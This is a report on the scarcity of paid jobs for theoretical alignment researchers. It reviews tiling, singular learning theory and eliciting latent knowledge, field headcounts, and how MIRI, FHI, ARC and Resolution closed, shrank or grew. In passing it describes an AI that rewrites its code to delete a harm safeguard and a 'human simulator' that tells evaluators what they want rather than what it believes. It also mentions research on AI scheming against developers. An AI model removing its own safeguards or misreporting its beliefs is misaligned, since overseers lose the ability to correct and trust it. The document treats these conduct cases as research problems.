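# The scarcity of paid positions for theoretical and conceptual alignment researchers

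## What theoretical and conceptual alignment researchers do, and who can pay them

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) defines AI alignment, which is one part of AI safety, as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. This definition does not specify whose wishes should count.

Most people who work on alignment do empirical research, which means they train, test or inspect existing AI models. A much smaller group works mainly with proofs, definitions and arguments, and few of them have salaried jobs. Some work on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, hoping to make alignment problems precise. Others work on learning theory, the mathematics of what a system will learn from its data and training. Others do conceptual alignment research, which clarifies problems,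 definitions and arguments, mostly without experiments or formal proofs. These kinds of research overlap, and work on a problem can start in one and end in another.

### Agents that modify themselves

Researchers have not agreed on a mathematical account of what makes something an agent, which is roughly a thing that models the world and picks actions to steer it. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) compares the account he hopes for to the Church–Turing thesis, which specified what "computation" means and let mathematicians work out what computers can and cannot do.

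Tiling is a long-standing problem in agent foundations. Suppose a developer builds an AI system with a safeguard against harming people, and the system can rewrite its own code. The safeguard is of little use if the system is motivated to delete it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as tiling if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so that they repeat from one moment to the next like tiles across a floor.

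The first attempts, from 2013, dealt with agents that act only on proof. Such an agent builds a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. Because the successor also acts only on proof, the first agent needs to prove the general principle that any action its successor proves safe is in fact safe. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this when both agents reason from the same axioms. It shows that a system of axioms can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only for statements S that the system can prove anyway. The agent therefore cannot trust all of its successor's proofs in advance. It would have to check each future decision separately before building the successor, which is hopeless if the successor is smarter.

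Demski and colleagues replace proof with probability, where, as Stuart Armstrong had noticed, Löb's theorem does not hold. Their agent follows updateless decision theory: it picks the policy (a complete rule from observations to actions) that it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. For any policy π, let eff(π) be a policy with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. Assume also that the world is fair, in the sense that only outward behaviour affects the expected payoff u:

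if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | π₁] = E[u | π₂].

The whole proof is that a self-modifying policy π and its counterpart eff(π) behave alike, so they have the same expected payoff, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

It comes easily because this agent settles everything in one vast calculation and never has to trust a later self whose thoughts it can't predict. A version that chooses one action at a time does have to, and this can lead it to a worse outcome. For example, it might be offered a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice wiped in between, and receive $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues first prove tiling for this version by assuming that such cases don't arise. They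 call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones. In a follow-up paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. *Understanding Trust project update* (Demski, 2026) describes this step as incremental.

Tiling predates today's language models, but researchers who study self-improving models still cite it. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) places tiling among the formal work on trusting successors, and treats it as an open question how goals and constraints persist when models repeatedly revise their own improvement process. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a related result, that no universal procedure can certify which proposed self-modifications are improvements.

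### Which solution training finds

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower its loss, a measure of error on the training data. Many different parameter settings give about the same loss. Two networks can produce the same outputs on the training data but compute them in different ways, and so produce different outputs on new data. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades, uses geometry to study models in which many settings fit the data about equally well.

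Its main lesson for alignment is about a trade between accuracy and simplicity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine two solutions: u is simple but misaligned, and v is complex but aligned. Each has a loss ℓ and a local learning coefficient λ, which measures complexity; a simple solution sits in a broad, flat basin of the loss landscape and has a low λ. Bayesian statistics assigns each region of parameters a probability in the light of n training examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the simple solution has the higher probability as long as

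n / log n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)).

In an invented example where the learning coefficients differ by 10 and the losses by 0.001, the right-hand side is 10,000, and the misaligned solution is favoured until there are about 117,000 examples. After that, the intended solution is favoured. So data that specify the right behaviour perfectly can still favour the wrong one if there are too few examples. When two solutions have equal loss, the learning coefficient alone determines which is favoured. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) builds on this point to develop a method for choosing training data to steer what a network develops.

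A large caveat is that most of the theorems concern Bayesian inference, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step and may not end up where the probability is highest. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) works around this by treating the neighbourhood of the current parameters as a small Bayesian model of its own. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite some experimental support, a 2025 study in which small networks learning linear regression first approached a simple solution and only later settled on a more complex one that had memorised its examples. The simple solution was the one that generalised, so while the theory predicts the order in which solutions appear, whether the simple one is the dangerous one depends on the task.

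### Getting a model to report what it believes

Conceptual research often begins with an ordinary word. In September 2026, Resolution advertised for philosophers to work out what it means for a model to represent one sense of "honesty" rather than another (*Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*). Researchers from a British government institute and a learning-theory group founded the organisation that year.

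The best-known problem about honesty is eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. The problem is how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including on matters its developers cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an AI weather reporter. The system and its developers both see measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but neither sees whether the sun was shining. The developers can reward correct answers about rainfall, but they cannot directly reward correct answers about sunshine because they don't know what those answers are. Two very different systems can then get perfect scores in training. A "direct translator" gives its own best guess about everything, while a "human simulator" gives whatever a human evaluator would judge to be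 true.

Friedl and colleagues use this to prove that no training strategy that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, because such feedback cannot distinguish the two systems. Training might still produce honest systems most of the time, and the result does not cover methods that look inside the model. The theorem turns a puzzle that its inventors stated informally in 2021 into a precise claim that others can challenge.

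Empirical researchers approach the same problem differently. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) presents a technique for training a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, then asking it at deployment to answer as if to an ideal evaluator. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's beliefs from many of its responses, then measures how much of the predictive power remains when only a single stated probability is used. For the best models, over 90 percent remained. This finding is useful, but it shows only that a model's statements fit the rest of its behavior, and a consistent human simulator might pass the same test.

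### How the work differs from experiments on models

Theoretical projects produce definitions, theorems or arguments, rather than the measurements, datasets or training methods that empirical projects produce. Sometimes a theoretical project's only result is the discovery that a promising definition fails.

It can take much longer to establish that a theorem is relevant than that it is correct. Any competent mathematician can check the first tiling proof in minutes, but not whether its assumptions will ever describe a real AI system. Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice. Altair expected even incremental results to take years, and after roughly a year of work he had no notable ones. Using the pace of a PhD as his guide, he hoped to have material that could make a paper by the end of year three and a substantial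 body of results, possibly negative, by the end of year six. In the comments on his agenda, one reader pressed for faster ways to tell whether such research is making progress, while another replied that pressure for speed and legibility drives people toward whatever is easy to see. Both have a point, but employers and funders have to decide whether to pay for such research before its relevance is clear.

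Theory requires little spending on equipment. Altair wrote that training neural networks made no sense for his research, and in its 2023 notice *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center likened its work to pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. The costs of such work are mostly salaries. Learning theory costs more when researchers test its predictions on large models. Timaeus (2026), a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, advertised for engineers to scale experiments to models of around 100 billion parameters.

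Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer people who doubt that alignment needs theory, since machine learning got this far with very little. Tinkerers built the engine first, and it needed thermodynamics only when rising pressures and temperatures began to kill people. The comparison supports theory in the long run, but it is weaker support for theorising about systems that do not exist yet, because the thermodynamicists had engines to study. Agent foundations rests on a further claim, made by Altair, that there may be only one chance to build a powerful system safely.

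### Who can pay

Nonprofits are the natural employers for these researchers, because a charity whose mission is alignment can justify hiring a theorist without a product or a place in an academic discipline. Examples include the Alignment Research Center and the Center on Long-Term Risk. The latter's *Updates* (2026) describes an empirical and a conceptual stream of research; the conceptual stream studies changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off. These nonprofits depend on donations and grants, which can be withdrawn. Timaeus lists as funders Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so losing the support of either could affect its ability to pay staff.

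Universities employ many mathematicians, statisticians and philosophers, and an academic with a permanent post has some freedom to take up alignment. *You Are What You Eat* has eight authors, five of whom gave a university address. But departments tend to hire for their own disciplines, so a geometer's or decision theorist's interest in alignment is incidental to the appointment. Someone like Altair, who rated his own mathematics at the level of a student halfway through the first semester of graduate school and worked outside the academic track, would have had little to offer a hiring committee. Timaeus is trying to work within the academic system through a fellows programme that lets tenured faculty and senior researchers keep their existing positions.

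Government institutes can pay for theory for the sake of public security, without waiting for a marketable result. UK AISI has done so by employing researchers on its alignment team and by funding outside projects. Its *Our priority research areas* lists the questions that its grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds work on, arranged by discipline and roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The programme awards grants in rounds, and that page listed applications as closed, with reopening expected in summer 2026.

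AI companies have the most obvious need for alignment and pay for a good deal of research on it, but they lean toward work that improves the next model. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for people who want to build and run machine learning experiments. In its advertisement for *Researcher, Alignment*, OpenAI says it focuses on "risks that we can quantify" and on places where its efforts make a tangible difference. Its second advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, covers both publishable results and techniques for deployed models, but none of the three posts is a good fit for someone who proves tiling theorems.

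AI companies hire philosophers. *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)*, a list on the philosophy news site Daily Nous that runs to July 2026, names Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales and several others at Google DeepMind. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote at length on whether AI systems would scheme against their developers, which is conceptual alignment research. Others on the list may work on the ethics of AI products or on a model's character, and The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that some critics dismiss the trend as "ethics-washing". So AI companies now employ at least some conceptual researchers, usually called philosophers. There is much less evidence of posts in agent foundations.

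The remaining payer is a funder or donor who supports an independent researcher, someone who works on grants or donations without an employer. Demski became one after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, closed its agent foundations team in 2024. That autumn, in *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) offered to mentor newcomers on tiling without pay. Grants and donations funded him for 2025 and 2026, and by January 2026 he was raising money for 2027. Later in 2026, his mentor profile (*Abram Demski*) at MATS, a fellowship programme that trains alignment researchers, listed him as a research scientist at an organisation called AFFINE.

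Support of this kind often needs an intermediary, because American donors can deduct gifts to registered charities from their taxable income but not gifts to individuals, and many foundations prefer to pay institutions. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a person or project that is not itself a charity, usually for a percentage of the money. The sponsor pays the researcher and does some bookkeeping, but this does not in itself make the researcher its employee.

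Arrangements like these make a headcount misleading. *You Are What You Eat* lists one researcher under both Timaeus and University College London, and an academic may spend one day a week on alignment. Counts of a field therefore often use full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-time people whose hours add up to full time. Two researchers working half time and five working one day of a five-day week are seven people but two FTE.

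## Headcounts of paid theoretical positions

### McAleese's count of September 2025

Headcounts of the AI safety field come from people who read organisations' websites and estimate how many researchers work there. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted in September 2025, covered more than a hundred organisations and estimated about 600 full-time equivalents (FTE) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 and 100. Technical AI safety includes work outside alignment, such as protecting AI systems from attack and testing them for dangerous abilities.

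McAleese looked for organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that compiles reports from the web. He then checked their websites, their publications and LinkedIn himself, and called the resulting figure an "intuitive guess". For AI companies, he relied partly on their research agendas and tried to include only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. He estimated 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

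McAleese's technical list has about 70 organisations. One version of his post gives a total of 620 active FTE and another gives 604, mostly because the 620 version mistakenly lists Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, at 10 and 40 FTE. After a reader asked about this, he replaced the two entries with one of 30. The better total is 604, since the rows of the corrected table add up to it when the three closed organisations are excluded.

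McAleese assigned each organisation to one research category. He put only three active organisations under agent foundations: Dovetail Research, which Altair founded (5 FTE), Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1). Their combined 8 FTE is 1.3 percent of the field, whichever total is used. The organisations he put under interpretability have 122 FTE, and those under evaluations, which test what models can do, have 100.

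The table also lists 10 FTE for MIRI's closed team, more than the three remaining organisations combined. MIRI itself is still on the non-technical list, as an advocacy group.

The size of the fall in the total is harder to estimate. McAleese assumed that every organisation had its current headcount in every year since it started, so his growth curves don't reliably show how many theorists had jobs in a particular year. For example, they put Dovetail at 5 FTE in 2024, but Dovetail's founder put the average for that year at 2 in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a yearly survey of the field. If CORAL and Orthogonal stayed the same size, agent foundations fell from about 15 FTE before MIRI's team closed to 8 in September 2025.

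### How the share depends on the definition

Agent foundations is the narrowest reasonable definition of theory. The table below starts with agent foundations and adds other organisations from McAleese's list, with his FTE estimates.

| What counts as theory | Organisations added | Total FTE | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations only | Dovetail 5, CORAL 2, Orthogonal 1 | 8 | 1.3% |
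| Also the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | ARC 4 | 12 | 2.0% |
| Also learning theory and similar research | Timaeus 8, Simplex 2, Steven Byrnes 1 | 23 | 3.8% |
| Also multi-agent and interdisciplinary groups | Vincent Conitzer's group 8, ACS 5, PIBBSS 5, Meaning Alignment Institute 3, Softmax 3 | 47 | 7.8% |

ARC is easy to classify, as the only organisation that McAleese labelled "theoretical AI safety research". Timaeus and Simplex are harder. McAleese categorised both under interpretability, and both test their mathematics on real networks, so counting all of their FTE as theory is generous. Byrnes works alone on how the brain produces social instincts, hoping that AI systems could learn something similar. His work is closer to theoretical neuroscience than to mathematics.

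The last row is even broader, adding groups that study how several agents interact or that bring in ideas from other disciplines, though much of their work may not be theory. Including them is defensible, but it raises the share to six times the narrowest figure only by changing who is counted. A claim that "one percent" or "eight percent" of the field does theory is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the groups included.

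Giving each organisation one category also hides theorists whose employers mostly do something else. All 50 FTE at UK AISI are in the evaluations category, although some members of its alignment team work on proofs. The Center on Long-Term Risk, with 5 FTE, is on the non-technical list, so its conceptual researchers aren't included in the 604. The figures also don't separate out the philosophers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

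### Errors and omissions

Readers of the post found several errors. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, wrote that the post's figure of 10 for the center should be about 18. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. These corrections barely change the count of theorists, but they show that guesses based on a website can be far off.

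More importantly, the same member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations, which left out many academics who work on AI safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese agreed. The member also said that many Chinese groups were missing, and the technical list does contain only one group from a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University.

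Someone else noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising. In 2022 he thought that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical AI safety in 2016, but his 2025 post implies more than 100. Perhaps each edition misses people who become visible only years later, in which case the true total today could be 50 to 100 percent higher than his current estimate. McAleese gave two other explanations. He had added more organisations, and he no longer assumed, as he had in 2022, that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily. That assumption gives lower figures for early years, so dropping it would raise the 2016 figure even if he had missed nobody. The revisions are therefore only weak evidence of a large undercount today.

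The effect of an undercount on the theorists' share depends on who is missing. If the true total is 50 to 100 percent higher and all the missing people do empirical research, the 23 FTE in the table's third row would be 1.9 to 2.5 percent of the field instead of 3.8 percent. But the list also understates the share by including 48 FTE at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which largely train or house researchers. Without them, the share would be 4.1 percent.

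Counting by organisation also tends to miss theorists who don't belong to one. McAleese gave Byrnes an entry of his own, but not Demski, who was living on grants and donations in 2025. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on a theory of how different minds could arrive at the same concepts, have no entry either. Adding these three people would barely change the field's total of 604, but it would raise the agent foundations total of 8 by more than a third.

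### A count by research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* avoids some of these problems by dividing the field by research agenda instead of by employer. It covers about 70 agendas, each a set of papers and people with similar aims and methods, over the year to 30 November 2025. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, but then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

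The theory chapter has nine entries, and eight of them come with an FTE estimate:

- 3 for Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that is meant to cover both humans and AI systems;
- 5 to 10 for "asymptotic guarantees", UK AISI's attempt to prove that a safety method would work if it had enough data and computing power;
- 1 to 10 for each of six others, including tiling, ARC's work on mathematical explanations of neural networks, and Wentworth's theory of concepts.

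The ninth entry, for agent foundations in general, names eight people but has no estimate.

The eight estimates add up to between 14 and 73 FTE. Arb estimates 50 to 100 FTE for sparse coding, a single family of interpretability techniques, and more than 500 "in some sense" for iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting it in response to its outputs. The iterative alignment figure is almost as large as McAleese's total for the whole field because it includes the teams at AI companies that do the later stages of training. Arb's theorists are therefore a much smaller share of Arb's total than of McAleese's.

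The sum of 14 to 73 is wide mainly because "1 to 10" is a loose estimate, and the true figures are probably near the low end. Only Demski is named under tiling, and the 2024 edition also put Dovetail at 1 to 10 before its founder gave the figure as 2. If the figure were 2 for all six entries listed at "1 to 10", the eight entries would total 20 to 25 FTE, though one correction is weak evidence for that.

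Some people also appear in more than one entry. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, are in both the entry on theories of concepts and one on predicting the behaviour of future AI systems. Without duplicates, the nine theory entries name 41 people. The lists are only examples and include people with other duties, so this is not a count of full-time researchers.

An FTE in these reviews is not always a paid position, either. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists Cadenza Labs, an empirical group, at 3 FTE and describes its funding as "self-funded / volunteers". It also lists the learning-theoretic agenda at 3 FTE, with $123,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. If that were all the money for both years, it would be about $20,000 per FTE per year, so either some of the funding was not public or some of the work was unpaid.

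Arb's review is also biased against theory. Arb says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about. Such a review leaves out the kind of theorist who has spent a year looking for the right definition.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted companies' safety papers and found few or none on three topics: models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them, safety among several interacting AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. According to the paper, companies were unlikely to gain much more incentive to work on these topics. None of the three is the same as theory, although research on interacting AI systems overlaps with the bargaining work at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Paper counts are also a poor measure of the number of theoretical positions,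 because theoretical work can be slow to produce papers.

### A range for late 2025

The two counts cover partly different people, so it makes sense to combine them. Arb's eight estimates include CORAL and ARC but leave out Dovetail, Orthogonal, Timaeus, Simplex and Byrnes. McAleese estimated 17 FTE in total for these five. Adding them gives 31 to 90 FTE for late 2025, or around 40 if the loose estimates are closer to 2 each.

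This range is a rough estimate of how many people do theoretical alignment research. Fewer have salaried jobs, because some live on grants and some may not be paid. The range also leaves out the company philosophers, the Center on Long-Term Risk, and most academics who work on relevant mathematics without calling it AI safety.

The range leaves out one large borderline case, guaranteed-safe AI. Researchers on this agenda want AI systems to produce plans or programs, each with a proof that it meets a safety specification. Arb estimates that the agenda has 10 to 100 FTE, with much of the money coming from ARIA, a British government research agency. McAleese's list gives ARIA 1 FTE, which cannot include all the outside researchers ARIA pays. Some of this work is pure mathematics and some is software engineering. If all of it counted as theory, the total could more than double.

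A figure of around 40 is probably too low for the end of 2026, though we can't tell from either count by how much. Resolution did not exist when either count appeared, and ARC and Iliad (a nonprofit for mathematical alignment research) expanded in 2026.

### Few positions and scarce positions

Even an exact headcount would not be enough to determine whether positions are scarce, because scarcity also depends on how many qualified people want them. Suppose 40 people have posts in theoretical alignment research. If 45 qualified people want such a post, almost all of them get one, and the field is small because few people want to do this work. If 400 want one, the field is turning away nine out of ten. If instead employers have 20 vacancies they cannot fill, the field is short of researchers rather than positions.

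To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many vacancies there are and how many qualified people would accept them at the pay offered. The second number is especially hard to estimate. Many people can prove theorems, but a theoretical alignment researcher also has to judge which theorems would matter, and employers may disagree about who can do that. The number also depends on pay, since a mathematician who would turn down a one-year grant might accept a permanent salary.

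The counts contain some hints that there are people without paid positions. Demski still wanted to do the work after his job at MIRI disappeared. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* who was working on foundational game theory wrote of being funded "by no one". But neither case shows how common this is, and we don't know whether any employer would have considered the commenter qualified. Empirical groups such as Cadenza also have volunteers, so unpaid work is not limited to theory.

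Headcounts alone don't show whether the field has too few theorists. One reader of McAleese's post thought 1,100 people was a "puny" number compared with the roughly 690,000 green jobs in the United Kingdom. McAleese replied that comparable projects vary enormously in size, from about 400,000 full-time equivalents for the Apollo programme to one, Isaac Newton, for the law of universal gravitation. The comparison is partly a joke, but it suits theory better than most fields because a single good idea can be worth more than many extra staff. It is still a weak argument for keeping the field small, since nobody knows in advance who will have the idea, and someone who can't get a paid position has less time to look for it.

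## How the main employers closed, shrank or grew

In a field of around 40 people, one employer's decision can remove a large share of the jobs. Between April and June 2024, two of the oldest employers of theorists stopped employing them when the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford closed and MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. Two years later, Resolution announced a grant of $160 million, and two smaller nonprofits, ARC and Iliad, said they were growing fast. But part of this growth comes from people changing employers, and little of it so far has been in agent foundations.

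### MIRI

MIRI has changed its purpose several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013, the year of the first tiling results. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new research programme that involved much more engineering, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this programme had largely failed.

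Soares's verdict was about the newer programme. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan. By 2023 they had decided to prioritise policy and communications over research, because they had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and because the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than they expected. At least one person at MIRI disagreed, arguing that research was what the organisation was best placed to do in the longer run.

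MIRI's agent foundations team lasted until the end of June 2024. MIRI announced in its newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues would leave and continue as independent researchers. Their jobs had depended on the confidence of Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and, in MIRI's word, "sponsored" it. The two had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available, though MIRI praised the team's research in the same announcement.

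MIRI's leaders considered keeping the team by changing what it worked on, or by making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor and funding restricted to that group. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. The leaders decided that parting made the most sense, but they didn't explain why they rejected the alternatives.

Lack of money did not force the decision. In a year-end update, MIRI (2024) expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and projected spending $5.6 million in 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. At that rate, the reserve would last just over two years. MIRI had planned a formal fundraiser for 2024, its first since 2019, but dropped the idea because it did not urgently need funds.

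These figures make MIRI's position in June look slightly better than it was. Earlier in 2024 MIRI had expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending by December, but it spent less than planned and its investments did well. Keeping the team, which McAleese put at 10 FTE, would also have added to its spending. If each person had cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), the same $16 million would have lasted about 1.7 years, below MIRI's target of two. So MIRI could have kept paying its theorists for some time, but it would have had to raise more money or build its communications and governance teams more slowly.

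The rejected sponsorship plan is better evidence that money was not decisive. Donations for the sponsored group's own work would presumably have funded it, costing MIRI little of its reserves, but MIRI still preferred to part ways.

MIRI was financially comfortable partly because of large donations in 2020 and 2021, when it was still mainly known for alignment research. Some of that money was probably still unspent after the theorists had gone. MIRI did not know how many of its 2019 funders would also support its policy work, which suggests that at least some of them had been paying for research.

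### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. It gave philosophers, mathematicians and others time to think about risks to humanity's long-term future, with AI prominent among them. Stuart Armstrong, whose observation about Löb's theorem helped later work on tiling, worked there for years.

According to the farewell statement on the institute's website, the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The university said little more in public than that it regularly reviews how it organises its research, so the only detailed account is the institute's own.

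Nobody disputes that the university made the decision. The freeze on fundraising stopped the institute from accepting donations, so a willing donor could not have saved it. The faculty did not have to dismiss anyone, because it could wait for the contracts to run out. The extra job security a theorist might expect at a university, compared with a small charity, comes with a permanent post, and a researcher on a fixed-term contract in an institute has much less of it.

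We can't say how many theoretical positions were lost when the institute closed. Its staff also worked on biological risks, AI policy and ethics, and some had left during the four-year freeze. The loss to alignment theory was probably smaller than the institute's fame suggests.

### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has always been small. Paul Christiano founded it after leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. When ARC recruited in 2023, its theory team had three permanent members (Christiano, Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton) and up to three temporary ones. In January 2024 ARC added a note to its job advertisement saying, without giving a reason, that it had paused hiring and expected to reopen in the second half of the year. People could still register interest, but ARC did not plan to process their applications until then.

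Christiano then went into government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. MIRI reported his appointment in the same newsletter in which it announced the end of its agent foundations team. Theorists looking for work in the first half of 2024 had poor prospects because MIRI was about to let its team go, the Oxford institute was closing, and ARC was not reading applications.

ARC has since started hiring again. It now takes on visiting researchers year-round, typically for ten weeks, and most of its permanent staff began that way. In the summer of 2026, Christiano returned as executive director and said that ARC would probably grow rapidly over the next few months. ARC's research aims to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does, precisely enough to predict how it will behave on new data.

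The growth had hardly begun by 20 September 2026, when ARC listed five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer) and one person in operations. That is two more researchers than its permanent team of 2023, and one more than McAleese's estimate of 4 FTE in September 2025. Christiano's return could account for the increase since then. The first two vacancies he announced were for a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of research. A new hiring round for researchers was to follow within months.

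Five may slightly overstate the number of full-time equivalents, because Christiano also spends a day a week advising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he hoped to help with oversight "in a critical moment". ARC still listed him as executive director eleven days later.

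He has promised to make ARC's research his main focus for six months, and he thinks that if its approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. A short, testable project makes it easier to tell whether the money is well spent, but it offers less job security, because a mathematician who joins in 2026 can't be sure that ARC will need the same work in 2028.

### How Timaeus and a government team became Resolution

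Resolution grew out of two existing employers. One was Timaeus, a mostly remote organisation for research and research training. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced it in October 2023. By its own account, Timaeus confirmed key predictions of singular learning theory in a series of papers and by the end of 2024 had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, which removed its chief worry that they would be too expensive to use. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct Timaeus's research.

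The other was the alignment team at UK AISI, whose members did their own research and funded outside theorists through the Alignment Project. The first round funded 60 projects, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the programme's total funding as £27 million. Each project could receive up to £1 million.

In June 2026 people from both groups launched a nonprofit called Sequent, which the AI research newsletter *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) described as the two groups joining forces. The founding team was Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI, and Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. Other researchers from both groups joined them. Two weeks later Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the nonprofit was changing its name to Resolution, because a friend and former colleague had launched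 a company called Sequent about a month before. He opened the first hiring round at the same time.

Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, was chief scientist of Resolution when Reed (2026) interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast on 29 June. UK AISI had offered its grantees support from its alignment team throughout their projects, including an expert to discuss ideas with. Unless it has replaced the people who left, it now has fewer experts to provide that support.

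Timaeus lost its head of research and two of the three people who had announced it in 2023. The third, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, is now executive director of Iliad. It is unclear whether Timaeus will keep employing researchers separately from Resolution. The people who started Timaeus, an eight-person group, went on to lead or co-found two other employers of theorists, which shows how small this labour market is.

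Resolution's founders argue that the existing theory nonprofits are too small to affect how companies train their largest models. Resolution wants to run several research areas side by side, because partial success in one may fill a gap in another. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and theorists try to design rules that make the best strategies safe ones. Such rules help only if training leads the systems to those strategies, and whether it does is a question for learning theory. The founders think superintelligence might arrive within a few years, which would leave time for very few exchanges between separate organisations that share ideas only every six months.

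The founders also have more practical reasons for wanting a large organisation. Companies may keep their newest models from outsiders who lack strong security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. Automating research, which the founders regard as essential, takes engineers and a great deal of computing. They also expected one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones.

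They may be right about all of this, but a large employer also concentrates the risk. Resolution plans to give a few research directors substantial freedom over what their groups study and whom they hire, which should make one person's loss of confidence less likely to end all the work at once. But the directors all report to Irving, and for now their money comes from one source.

### The $160 million grant

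After the name change, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and will initially be the only funder. At the launch, the founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million.

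This is far larger than any earlier sum in this section. The base alone is about 19 times MIRI's projected total spending for 2024. The speed is also unusual, because theorists who depend on small grants can spend much longer than six weeks arranging one year of salary.

The number of jobs the grant will pay for is harder to estimate because Resolution didn't announce how many years it would last. At its launch, Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalents in two years, by mid-2028. If it averaged 60 people, the base would come to $600,000 per person per year over three years, or $360,000 over five. Besides salaries, that money has to cover grants to other groups, infrastructure shared across the field, and computing for experiments and for AI systems that help with the mathematics.

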